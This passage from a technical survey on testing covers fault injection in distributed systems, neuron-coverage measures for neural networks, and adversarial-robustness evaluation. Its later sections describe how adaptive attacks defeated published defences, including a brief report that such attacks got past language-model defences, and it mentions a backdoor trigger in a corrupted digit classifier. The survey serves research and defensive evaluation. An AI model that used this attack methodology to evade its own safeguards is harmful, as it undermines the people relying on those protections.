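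In the etcd example, even the right split exposes the failure only if a write on the larger side is followed by a read on the smaller one. Majumdar and Niksic calculate the chance of this for a simplified test that splits five nodes into groups of two and three, then sends two random operations to random nodes. The old leader is in the smaller group with probability 2/5, the first operation is a suitable write with probability 3/15, and the second is a suitable read with probability 2/15. All three happen in about 1.1% of tests, so a run of 300 tests would miss the failure about 4% of the time.

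How the tester randomises also matters. Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees*, found that a more structured random method did better than naive random exploration. Drăgoi, Enea and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Consensus Implementations using Communication Closure*, limited the number of failures in each run and found previously unknown bugs in production systems.

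### Coverage feedback

*Testing Storage-System Correctness* (2026), a survey, credits Jepsen-style testing with finding many bugs but calls its choice of faults "largely ad hoc and coverage-unaware". More systematic methods cover more cases, but they need a model of the system or detailed records of its runs, and they scale poorly with the number of possible faults and timings.

Fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code. Code coverage is a poor guide for a distributed system, because two runs can execute the same lines on every machine and still leave the machines with conflicting records of which one is the leader. *Model-Guided Fuzzing of Distributed Systems* (Gulcan, Ozkan and Majumdar, 2024) instead measures coverage on an abstract model of the system, and its fuzzer favours tests that bring the model into new states.

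On programs that keep several machines in agreement, the model-guided fuzzer reached higher coverage and found bugs faster than both purely random exploration and random exploration guided by other kinds of coverage. It found 12 previously unknown bugs, four of which the other methods couldn't detect. Someone has to write the model, though, and a mistake in it could steer the fuzzer away from important cases.

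### Recent comparisons on the same systems

Two trials from 2026 compared ways of choosing faults on four small benchmark applications. FastFI uses the lineage-driven approach with a faster solver and adjusts the number of simultaneous faults as results come in. It took 76% less time on average than earlier methods.

SequenceFI chooses when to inject a fault as well as where. It compares records of earlier runs to find events that distinguish the intended moment from similar earlier moments. In nine scenarios, it found a suitable configuration, on average, on the first attempt. It reduced total search time by 96% compared with a method that used the same kind of records but chose timings at random.

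These are large savings, but each tool's developers ran their own trial, and SequenceFI's result measures how quickly a tool can produce a timing chosen in advance, which is a different task from finding unknown failures. The benchmark applications are also fragile. When FastFI's developers made single calls fail in an online shop called Online Boutique, 17 of the 19 faults they tried broke the page, mostly because the shop has no fallbacks. Searching for combinations of faults adds little when nearly every fault breaks the page on its own. The benefit may be greater at a company like Netflix, where single faults often have no visible effect.

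### What network splits do to real systems

Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems*, studied 136 failures in 25 widely used systems. They took 88 from bug trackers and 16 from Jepsen reports, and found the other 32 with their own tool, NEAT. They left out low-priority reports and any failure that a simple crash could also cause.

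The paper classifies 80% of the failures as catastrophic, though its counts for the individual systems add up to 104 of 136, or 76%. A catastrophic failure is one in which the system crashed or broke one of its guarantees, for example by losing data. About 90% of the failures gave the user no warning, and 21% left damage that remained after the network recovered.

Most of them needed no elaborate circumstances:

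| Property of the failure | Share of the 136 failures |
|---|---|
| Can occur when a single node is isolated | 88% |
| Needs at most three events besides the split | 83% |
| Reproducible with three nodes | 83% |
| Reproducible with five nodes | 100% |
| Reproducible in tests with a tool like NEAT | 93% |

These figures support Majumdar and Niksic's explanation, since random tests have a good chance of hitting a failure that involves few nodes and few events. The last figure is slightly too high because it includes failures that NEAT found, and a tool can only find failures that tests can reproduce. Excluding those failures, it would be about 91%.

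Alquraan and colleagues used NEAT to test seven systems with short programs of about 30 lines, which split the network, sent a few requests and checked the results. They found 32 failures, with at least one in each system, and 30 were catastrophic. But 24 of the 32 came from two systems, Ignite and Terracotta, and several may have the same underlying cause.

Alquraan and colleagues describe the systems in the study as generally well engineered and thoroughly tested. They don't report code coverage, so the results can't show whether systems with higher coverage handled network splits better. The researchers were able to examine developers' tests for some of these failures. Most of those tests simulated the split for one component on one side, so they couldn't detect that the two sides had elected different leaders.

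### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Injected faults tend to be simpler than real ones. Alquraan and colleagues mention a hardware fault that let the main server send messages but not receive them. The backup server kept getting signals that the main server was healthy, so it never took over, and the system hung. A test that only switched off the main server would have missed this failure.

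Alvaro and Tymon argue that testers don't need to imitate every cause of failure, because the calling program sees only an error, a corrupted response or a delay. They conjecture that injecting only delays, and only where components meet, would expose most bugs in fault handling. The payment example limits this argument, because a delay before the charge and a delay after it require different responses. SequenceFI's developers classified 38,631 operations in eight public collections of programming interfaces and found that 51% could change stored data or have other lasting effects, so the problem could be widespread.

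Network splits are common in practice. Research cited by Alquraan and colleagues found that they occurred as often as once a week in some networks and took from tens of minutes to hours to repair. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza et al., 2018) cites a study in which network incidents contributed to 15% of 597 outages of online services.

To find bugs, a tester only needs to inject faults that could plausibly happen, even if the test produces them a thousand times more often than they occur in practice. To estimate how often users will see a failure, the tester must also inject faults at their real frequencies, which are seldom known for combinations of faults. Netflix's 11 critical failures are therefore good evidence of 11 weaknesses, but they don't give a failure rate.

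### Experiments on live systems

An experiment that finds a critical failure in a live system usually causes that failure for some users. Netflix limited the harm by injecting faults into a small fraction of individual requests instead of shutting down whole machines. It experimented on live traffic because it had no test environment of comparable size and couldn't safely replay old requests. Repeating them might change stored data.

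Alvaro and colleagues think live experiments may be worthwhile even for companies with a good test environment, since companies can tell only from real customers' devices whether those customers got what they wanted. They accept that the right choice depends on the company. The case for live experiments is weaker for databases, because every failure in Alquraan and colleagues' study could be reproduced on five nodes, which can run as virtual machines on one physical computer.

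### Fault lists that repeat the designers' assumptions

Designers who write the list of faults for their own system may leave out the ones they never considered, much as a programmer who misunderstands a specification can repeat the mistake in a test. For example, Alquraan and colleagues found that developers of several systems assumed an unreachable node had stopped running, although it may still be accepting requests after a network split.

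Another assumption was that if one node can reach a service, every node can. This assumption fails in a partial split, where two groups of nodes lose contact with each other but a third group can still reach both. In MongoDB, a partial split between two copies of a database could make them take turns as leader. Each copy concluded that the other had crashed, and a third program that could reach both kept telling the current leader to step down. The database didn't serve requests during each leader election. Partial splits caused 29% of the failures in the study. In *Understanding Partial Network Partitioning*, Alfatafta, Alkhatib and colleagues later examined partial splits in 12 systems and found that partially cutting off a single node could be catastrophic.

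Choosing faults at random doesn't add new kinds of fault. A tool that makes only complete two-way network splits will never produce a partial one, however long it runs. Tracing can reveal a dependency that the designers forgot, but the tester still decides what kinds of fault to inject. Outside testers such as Kingsbury offer better protection, as do lists based on failures that have happened elsewhere. Alquraan and colleagues made NEAT able to create partial and one-way splits after finding both in reports from real networks.

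The designers' assumptions can also affect the oracle. Majumdar and Niksic's theorem guarantees only that random tests will produce the required splits, and the programmer must still define correct behaviour. After some failures, developers changed the documented guarantees instead of fixing the program. Redis's documentation now warns that the database can lose writes during a split, so a checker based on that documentation would accept a loss that users may still care about.

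## Experiments on coverage measures for neural networks

Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from the learned weights and not from the program that applies them. One layer of a simple network takes a single line of Python:

```
def layer(x, weights, bias):
    return np.maximum(0, weights @ x + bias)
```

The code for each neuron adds up the weighted inputs and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. A network that recognises handwritten digits can share this code with one that has random weights and recognises nothing. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of the networks they tested, one randomly picked input ran all the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed measuring coverage by counting the neurons activated instead of the lines of code run.

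### Neuron coverage

A test activates a neuron if the neuron's output is above a threshold t. For a set of tests T and a network with the set of neurons N, neuron coverage is

$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \mathrm{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for at least one}\ x\in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

(The formula that Pei and colleagues printed has "for all" in place of "for at least one". Taken literally, it would mean that adding a test could never raise coverage.)

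A network with four neurons is enough to show how little full coverage can mean. Suppose it looks at images of two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. An image shows either a plain surface, with two equal pixels, or an edge, with pixels that differ by at least 0.4. If L and R are the left and right pixels, the neurons are

- n₁ = max(0, L − R)
- n₂ = max(0, R − L)
- n₃ = max(0, L + R − 1)
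- n₄ = max(0, 1 − L − R)

The network outputs "edge" if n₁ + n₂ + 0.5n₃ + 0.5n₄ is above 0.3. All its training images had medium brightness, with n₃ and n₄ never above 0.3, so training created no pressure to remove the last two terms.

| L, R | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | Score | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | edge | edge |
| 0.2, 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | edge | edge |
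| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | edge | plain |

With a threshold of 0, the first two images activate all four neurons, and the network gets both right. Both images show edges, so these tests reach 100% neuron coverage without including a plain surface. The white image in the last row exposes the fault, but adding it does not change coverage.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) note in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a few training images can be enough to reach 100% neuron coverage. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) gave a digit classifier 800 images of a single digit and found 100% coverage at threshold 0.

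A higher threshold makes full coverage harder to reach, but then the result depends on the threshold. At 0.5, the two edge images activate only n₁, and coverage drops from 100% to 25%.

### Finer measures

Other measures use the values a neuron takes, not only whether it is active. K-multisection coverage divides the range between each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. One test reaches at most one section per neuron, so m tests can cover at most m/k of the sections, and full coverage with k = 1,000 takes at least 1,000 tests. Boundary coverage counts outputs above or below that range, and strong activation coverage counts only those above it. Top-k coverage counts the neurons that were among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

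Sun and colleagues adapted to neural networks MC/DC, the aviation software criterion that requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision on its own. In their strictest version, the condition is a neuron and the decision is a neuron in the next layer. Two tests cover this pair of neurons if the earlier neuron changes sign between the tests, no other neuron in its layer does, and the later neuron changes sign too.

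Usman and colleagues measured many of these on the standard test images for two common benchmarks, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes):

| Measure | LeNet-1 on MNIST | ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 31% | 99% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 24% | 14% |
| K-multisection, k = 10 | 95% | 99% |
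| K-multisection, k = 1,000 | 60% | 71% |
| Boundary coverage | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| MC/DC, strictest version | 6% | 25% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts the photograph classifier's neuron coverage from 99% to 14% on the same images, so a coverage figure means little without its threshold. Boundary coverage is low because the test images closely resemble the training images.

### What DeepXplore claimed

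Pei and colleagues used neuron coverage in DeepXplore, a tool that searches for inputs on which a network fails. Newly generated images have no labels, so the tool compares several networks trained for the same task, as Csmith's developers did with C compilers. This comparison likewise misses any mistake that all the networks share.

The search starts from an image that every network puts in the same class c. It then picks one network j, and a neuron n that no test has activated yet, and changes the image to increase

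$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, fₙ(x) is the output of the chosen neuron, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the tester sets. The first two terms push the image toward one that network j classifies differently from the others, while the last raises coverage. The tool calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, and changes the image in the direction that increases the total. Constraints keep the images plausible, for example by allowing only changes in overall brightness or small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens.

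DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks with a combined 132,057 neurons. One driving network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right and into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker. On average, the tool took a second on a laptop to find an error in a network. The inputs it generated reached about 34% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs, and retraining on the generated inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%.

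These results are strong evidence for the tool but weaker evidence for coverage. Two of the three terms steer the search directly toward disagreement, and a search using only those two could have found many of the same errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) likewise argues that the faults earlier work credited to high coverage were more likely found by deliberately searching for mistakes. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial inputs (inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake) turned up almost everywhere in the space that the finer measures divide up. If so, testing a new section of that space is no more likely to reveal a failure than testing one already covered.

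### Coverage and robustness across 100 networks

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10 for *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They attacked each classifier with three methods and retrained it separately on the adversarial images from each attack, which gave them 100 networks, including the originals. They compared eight coverage measures with two kinds of robustness score. The CLEVER score estimates how much an image has to change before the network might change its answer. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the network's output can change for a given change in the input, so a lower value indicates a more robust network.

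Neuron coverage had a Kendall's τ of −0.16 to −0.29 with the CLEVER score, so in about 58% to 65% of network pairs, the one with higher coverage was less robust. Neuron coverage did not correlate significantly with the Lipschitz constant. Of the other coverage measures, only strong activation coverage correlated positively with robustness, and that correlation was weak and limited to CIFAR-10.

Dong and colleagues ran the same standard test images on every network, so coverage varied only because the networks did. A negative τ means that networks in which these images activate more neurons tend to be slightly less robust. The comparison doesn't directly test whether, for a given network, a test set with higher coverage would expose more failures.

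Dong and colleagues measured how much the adversarial images raised coverage when added to the test set, and how much more robust the network was after retraining. The two were unrelated for every measure, except that top-k coverage had a negative correlation with the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. They offer two tentative explanations. The coverage measures may be too easy to satisfy to separate robust networks from fragile ones. Retraining may also change the network's behaviour everywhere, whereas a programmer fixing a bug can repair one faulty line and leave the rest alone.

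### Searching for failures with coverage as a goal

A more direct test is to add coverage to a search that already works and see whether the search finds more defects. In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) added a term that rewards higher neuron coverage to existing attack algorithms. The searches with higher coverage exposed fewer defects, produced less natural images, and led to predictions more biased towards particular classes. A tester wants the opposite, since an unnatural image may never occur in use and a tester learns little about the other classes from failures concentrated in a few.

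A likely reason is that the search can distort the input only by a limited amount, and it uses part of that amount to push an inactive neuron over its threshold. This usually requires a different change from the one that flips the network's answer.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared two separate kinds of search. DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer, applies random changes such as rotation, blur or added noise. A gradient-based attack calculates which small pixel changes are most likely to cause a mistake. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with more networks, larger images and a second, cheaper attack. (The first author is Zhou Yang, not the Yang of the C compiler study.)

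Yang and colleagues confirmed that the gradient-based attacks cause significantly more misclassifications. They also split DeepHunter's failing images into those that raised coverage and those that didn't, and retrained networks on each group. If coverage identifies better tests, the images that raised it should produce better networks. The difference was not statistically significant on any of 11 quality measures, though the lowest p-value was 0.079, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit.

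One result is more favourable to coverage-driven search. Retraining on gradient-based attacks didn't repair the failures that DeepHunter found, and it made the networks less accurate on DeepHunter's images. Retraining on DeepHunter's images didn't repair the failures from the attacks either. Retraining on the attacks still didn't repair DeepHunter's failures when Yang and colleagues limited DeepHunter to changes in brightness, contrast, noise and individual pixels. This counts against the explanation that Yan and colleagues had suspected, which was that DeepHunter can rotate and blur images and gradient-based attacks can't.

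The two searches therefore find different weaknesses, and a tester who runs only the more productive one will miss some. This difference may not be due to coverage, however, because even the restricted DeepHunter can darken a whole image, whereas the attacks allow only a small change to each pixel. A version of DeepHunter that makes the same random changes but ignores coverage might find the same failures.

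### The person-detection study

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, ran that kind of comparison on a more practical task, finding people in photographs of crowds. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on 10,000 images, then searched for bugs by altering another 5,000. An altered image counted as a bug if the detection score fell to 60% or less of its original value (30% in a stricter version). In some runs, the altered image also had to have higher coverage than the original. They then added the bugs to the training data and retrained the detector.

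The figures below are average relative improvements in the detection score over the original detector:

| Images added in retraining | Images used for the final test | Coverage required | Coverage ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | Adversarial | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Natural changes | Corrupted | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial | Corrupted | 35.9% | 36.4% |

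Requiring higher coverage didn't help in any of the four cases. It probably didn't hurt either, because each figure in the last column averages only two detectors, and the two behind the 63.5% in the first row differed by 10 percentage points. The bugs may not account for all of the large improvements, since the retrained detectors also had more images to learn from, and they improved by about 26% on ordinary images.

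Pavlitskaya and colleagues also measured the original detector's neuron coverage on each kind of image. With a threshold of 0.5, it was 56.4% on ordinary images, 57.0% on adversarial ones and 56.1% on images corrupted by effects such as noise. Coverage barely changed even though the detection score fell from 43.5% on ordinary images to 28.7% on adversarial ones and 25.3% on corrupted ones.

### Gaps that the training and test images share

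Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, raise an objection that a better coverage formula wouldn't resolve. A network's neurons respond to features it learned in training, so high coverage means that the tests exercised many of those features. A test set can do this simply by sharing the training set's biases.

In the two-pixel example, medium-bright test images reach full coverage because they resemble the training images, but neither set includes a white surface. Similarly, a network trained only on sunny photographs of animals may have no neuron that responds to an animal in the dark. Neuron coverage would then not reveal that this case is untested, just as code coverage does not reveal missing code.

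Adding more images doesn't solve the problem if people collect them in the same way. For a collection of n images out of N possible ones, the expected squared error of the measured accuracy is

$$\rho^2\times\frac{N-1}{n}\times\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\times\sigma^2,$$

where σ² is the variance of the network's results over all images, and ρ² is the average squared correlation between whether an image gets into the collection and whether the network handles it correctly. Goldman and Tsotsos take ρ² = 0.01, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, and suppose that the collection includes half of all possible images. The error is then σ²/100, the same as for 100 images chosen at random. Nobody knows the real correlation for image collections, and it could be much smaller than 0.1. But a tester can't calculate it from the collection alone, and a coverage measure doesn't provide it.

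### What the finer measures can detect

Usman and colleagues found some support for the finer measures. They made sets of 800 images of digits, with between one and ten different digits in each set. Eleven of 14 measures were highest for the set with all ten digits. Accuracy stayed between about 96% and 97.5%, so it did not show that some sets were missing most of the digits. Ten of the 14 measures also rose as adversarial images replaced up to a tenth of an ordinary set. Only five rose when the replacements carried a backdoor trigger, a small white square that made a deliberately corrupted network classify the image as a 7. Those five were both k-multisection measures, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage and one version of top-k coverage.

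The two-pixel network shows why boundary measures can succeed where plain neuron coverage fails. On the white image, n₃ is 1, above its training maximum of 0.3, so strong activation coverage rises. It would also rise for an image with pixels of 1 and 0.5, which the network correctly calls an edge. A value outside the training range is therefore a sign that an image is unusual, but it doesn't establish that the network will misclassify it.

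Usman and colleagues also rescale each measure in their graphs by its own largest change, so a tiny increase can look as large as a substantial one. They conclude that many existing measures don't respond to diversity or to defects. Still, the better ones need no labels, so they are easy to calculate on thousands of new images before a person checks any.

Another defence is to stop treating all neurons alike. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) identify the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions, then use them to judge how varied a test set is in meaning. They report that this works on several networks and datasets, but they developed the measure themselves. The argument has continued, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews a newer criterion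 that works layer by layer and accounts for the distribution of neuron outputs.

### Measuring the inputs instead

Testers can also measure how much the inputs differ from one another instead of measuring neuron activity. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) argues for this approach because code coverage assumes that inputs that exercise the same part of a system tend to succeed or fail together. This assumption doesn't hold for adversarial inputs, since a network can give different answers for two nearly identical images. More varied inputs also don't necessarily raise neuron coverage.

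In the two-pixel example, a simple diversity measure is the distance from a new image to the nearest existing test. A near copy of the first test, with pixels of 0.9 and 0.31, has a distance of 0.01, while the white image has a distance of about 0.7. The diversity measure therefore ranks the white image, which exposes the fault, above the near copy, while neuron coverage ranks them equally. For real photographs, the distance between pixel values is a poor measure of difference, because moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel. The tester has to choose a better measure, which can still miss differences that matter.

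Input measures also have a practical advantage. Retraining changes the neurons, so a team has to recalculate neuron coverage for every new version of the network, while the diversity of the test images stays the same. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, mention this extra work but recommend using both kinds of measure, because together they give more assurance.

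Surprise adequacy combines the two by using the network's neuron outputs to measure how far a test is from the training data. Dong and colleagues describe two versions. One estimates how likely the test's pattern of outputs would be among the training images, and the other calculates its distance from their patterns. By the second method, the white image is at least 0.7 away from any training image, because its n₃ is 1 and theirs never exceeds 0.3. Surprise adequacy partly addresses Goldman and Tsotsos's point, since it rewards tests that differ from the training data. But it can only score the images somebody supplies, and it scores random noise as very surprising even though noise isn't worth testing. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, surprise adequacy predicted robustness no better than neuron coverage did.

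A coverage measure could also count features that people can name. Pei and colleagues illustrate neuron coverage with a network in which one neuron detects noses and another detects red. Ordinary photographs rarely activate both at once, so a network that mistakes a clown's face for a car could pass its tests. A tester who learns that no test combined "nose" and "red" knows what picture to look for, which would not be clear from learning only that neuron 4,812 is uncovered. But a neuron often has no single meaning, as Pei and colleagues acknowledge. Sun and colleagues allow a feature to be a group of neurons, but someone still has to find the right group and name it.

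### Language models

The experiments above didn't test language models, so they don't show whether neuron coverage is equally uninformative for them. The threshold problem may be worse there, because a language model computes each neuron's output anew for every token (a word or piece of a word). If a neuron exceeds its threshold on one token in a thousand, independently across tokens, a 3,000-token prompt has a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95%, chance of activating it at least once. One long document could therefore bring coverage close to its maximum, leaving almost nothing for a second test to add.

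Surprise measures require the training data, which outside testers seldom have. Measures of input diversity require neither the data nor access to the neurons, but two prompts can differ in every word and still describe the same task. Testers can avoid this problem by counting what each test requires the system to do, with a list of requirements like the one Tambon and colleagues used for programming tasks.

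## Scenario suites, random perturbation and adversarial search in learned systems

A classifier can score well on ordinary test photographs and fail when an attack makes small changes to them. In the November 2020 list from RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, an ordinary classifier got 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs right, compared with 91.10% for the top-ranked entry. When an attack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 0.00% and the top-ranked entry's fell to 65.87%.

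Anyone choosing between these two networks by their score on a fixed set of photographs would have picked the fragile one. Adding weak random noise to the photographs probably wouldn't have changed the choice, because such noise rarely changes a classifier's answer.

### Why random noise misses what a search finds

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculate how much larger a random change to an input has to be to switch the predicted class than the smallest change that does so. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds up the results and a constant to get a score, f(x) = w·x + b. It chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative.

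The shortest way to a score of zero is straight along w, and its length is

$$r^* = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Now suppose the tester picks a direction v at random and moves along it, forwards or backwards, until the answer flips. Only the part of the movement that lies along w changes the score. If φ is the angle between v and w, the tester has to move a distance of

$$|t| = \frac{r^*}{|\cos\varphi|}.$$

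To find the typical size of cos φ, turn the coordinate axes so that the first one points along w. Then cos φ is the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/d on average. A typical cos φ is therefore about 1/√d, and a typical random change has to be about √d times as long as the smallest one. With 10,000 inputs, the factor is about 100. (For half of all directions it is above 148, because cos φ is often smaller than its typical size.)

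Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either +1 or −1, and the score is 10. Changing each pixel by 0.001 in the direction that lowers the score brings it to zero. If the tester changes each pixel by 0.01, ten times as much, but chooses each direction by coin toss, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by only about 1. Reaching zero would take a move ten times that size, which is so unlikely that a trillion such tests would almost certainly all pass.

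Those passes would be good evidence that random noise almost never causes a failure. They don't measure the risk from an attacker, who can cause a failure every time with a much smaller change. As with the FFmpeg fault, the failure rate depends on who chooses the inputs.

In a deep network, the boundary between two classes is curved, so a random step could meet it sooner or later than it would meet a flat one. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the √d rule still holds, up to a constant, if the boundary bends little enough. They tested a more general version of the rule on four image classifiers. In this version, the tester picks m directions at random and searches for the smallest harmful change that combines them, which should be √(d/m) times as long as the smallest harmful change in any direction. When m was 1% of d, the predicted ratio was 10, and the measured averages were between 10.4 and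 11.

This experiment didn't cover the case of a single random direction, where the theory needs the boundary to be flattest. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) fills part of this gap. It reports that similar bounds for purely random noise accurately predicted the robustness of deep image classifiers.

The general version also matters for testing because it shows that even a limited search can find much smaller harmful changes than chance does. With 10,000 input dimensions, a search confined to 100 random directions needs a change 10 times the smallest one that alters the output, compared with about 100 times for a change in a single random direction. Fawzi and colleagues note that the change found by the limited search may still be too small for people to notice.

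The √d rule applies to noise spread evenly over all directions. Fog, blur and a dirty lens alter many pixels together, and can do much more damage than noise of the same overall size. In the person-detection study by Pavlitskaya and colleagues, images with noise and other corruptions lowered the detector's score slightly more than adversarial images did. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the ranking, collects models that withstand common corruptions separately from those that withstand attacks.

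### Defences that passed their own tests

Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial inputs for image classifiers, and most tests of them follow the gradient, as DeepXplore does. A defence can pass such a test by making the gradient useless, even though the harmful inputs still exist. A coverage-guided fuzzer gets stuck in the same way when a program compares four letters in a single step.

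*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven depended on gradients that misled the attacker's search. Attacks designed for each defence reduced the accuracy of six to between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the seventh, which kept 55%.

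The other two used adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial inputs as well as ordinary ones. One of them kept 47% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that invalidated its claims. The other kept 15%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the experiments used different image collections and allowed changes of different sizes.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs that a test is too weak. One is that an attack sometimes fails even when it may change a picture without limit. Such an attack is flawed, because it could replace the whole picture with another one and fool any classifier. Looking for this sign checks the test itself, much as mutation testing checks a test suite.

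Other researchers then began to treat the five signs as a conclusive test. But a defence can show none of the signs and still appear robust because its gradients are misleading, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022). *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that an automatic check detected 11 of 12 configurations already known to have this problem. With only 12 cases, the 95% interval for the detection rate is 64% to 100%, and unknown kinds of the problem may be harder to detect.

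Adaptive evaluations, which use attacks designed for the specific defence being tested, went from almost unused for new defences in 2017 to nearly universal by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke 13 defences from three leading conferences, although almost all had been through an adaptive evaluation. Under the new attacks, most did no better than an undefended or standard baseline model. The researchers sent their results to the developers of every defence, and all but one team replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

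Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences for variety rather than at random. They reported every defence they initially selected, so they didn't leave out any that held up. Even if the 13 were a random sample, 13 failures out of 13 would be compatible with up to about 21% of such defences holding up.

One common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Developers had usually tested their own defences, so they could easily miss a weakness in testing that they had already missed in design. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original evaluations. But no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences, and they conclude that adaptive evaluation can't be automated.

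Later defences also failed against adaptive attacks. According to *Keep It Real* (2025), the developers of one model claimed that it beat the models ranked on RobustBench, but other researchers used adaptive attacks to show that it was still very vulnerable. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks also got past language-model defences that had looked strong against fixed sets of prompts.

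Measuring progress is harder for language models than for image classifiers. An image classifier is tested on one task, with a numerical limit on the attacker's changes, so researchers can agree on what counts as a failure. *Position* (2025) argues that a general-purpose language model has no single task to protect, which makes robustness problems less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate.

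### Where the robustness benchmarks stand

RobustBench tests every classifier with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Its developers consider adaptive evaluations valuable but very slow and impossible to standardise. They therefore restrict the kinds of model they accept, flag results that may be unreliable, and invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks.

The fixed set is strong enough to expose many weak defences. In the list from November 2020, four proposed defences with ordinary accuracy of 89% to 94% had a robust accuracy below 2%. However, robust accuracy under a fixed set of attacks is only an upper limit, because adding another attack can lower the figure by finding harmful changes that the four missed, but can never raise it.

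*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the best classifier in the CIFAR-10 ranking had a robust accuracy of 75.28%, about nine points higher than the best in the 2020 list. The average over 98 classifiers, all published between 2018 and 2024, was 53.44%. Averages were lower on two harder tasks, at 32% for photographs in 100 classes and 47% for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, even though the attacks on ImageNet could change each colour value by only half as much.

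Robust classifiers are also less accurate on ordinary photographs. The best one gets 93.6% of them right, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes. On average, the 98 robust classifiers scored 12 percentage points lower than the best ordinary one. Much of that gap reflects older or weaker network designs. When Bunzel compared 96 of the robust classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the average loss was only about 7.6 points.

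Training a network against one kind of change also doesn't protect it against all others. Some limits apply to the change in each pixel, and others to the total change over the image. *Auto-ART* tested ten models under several such limits and found that the worst result was 23.5 points lower on average. Anyone citing a robust accuracy therefore has to say which changes the attacker could make, just as they would have to give the threshold for neuron coverage.

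The quality of the attacks matters as much as their number. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) that many robustness tests use unverified attack implementations, mismatched models and unequal computing time. Their benchmark ranks attack programs under identical conditions so testers can choose one that works.

### How scenario suites count coverage

A test for a self-driving car is usually a situation, called a scenario, rather than a single image. The tester chooses a road, the weather, the starting positions and speeds of the vehicles and pedestrians, what each one does, and the condition for passing, such as staying at least a metre away from any obstacle. A simulator then generates the output of the car's cameras and other sensors, and the driving software steers the simulated car.

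Engineers write scenarios because they can't demonstrate the failure rates they need by driving at random. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a target of at most one failure in 100 million driving hours. Demonstrating that target would take 300 million failure-free hours by the 3/n rule.

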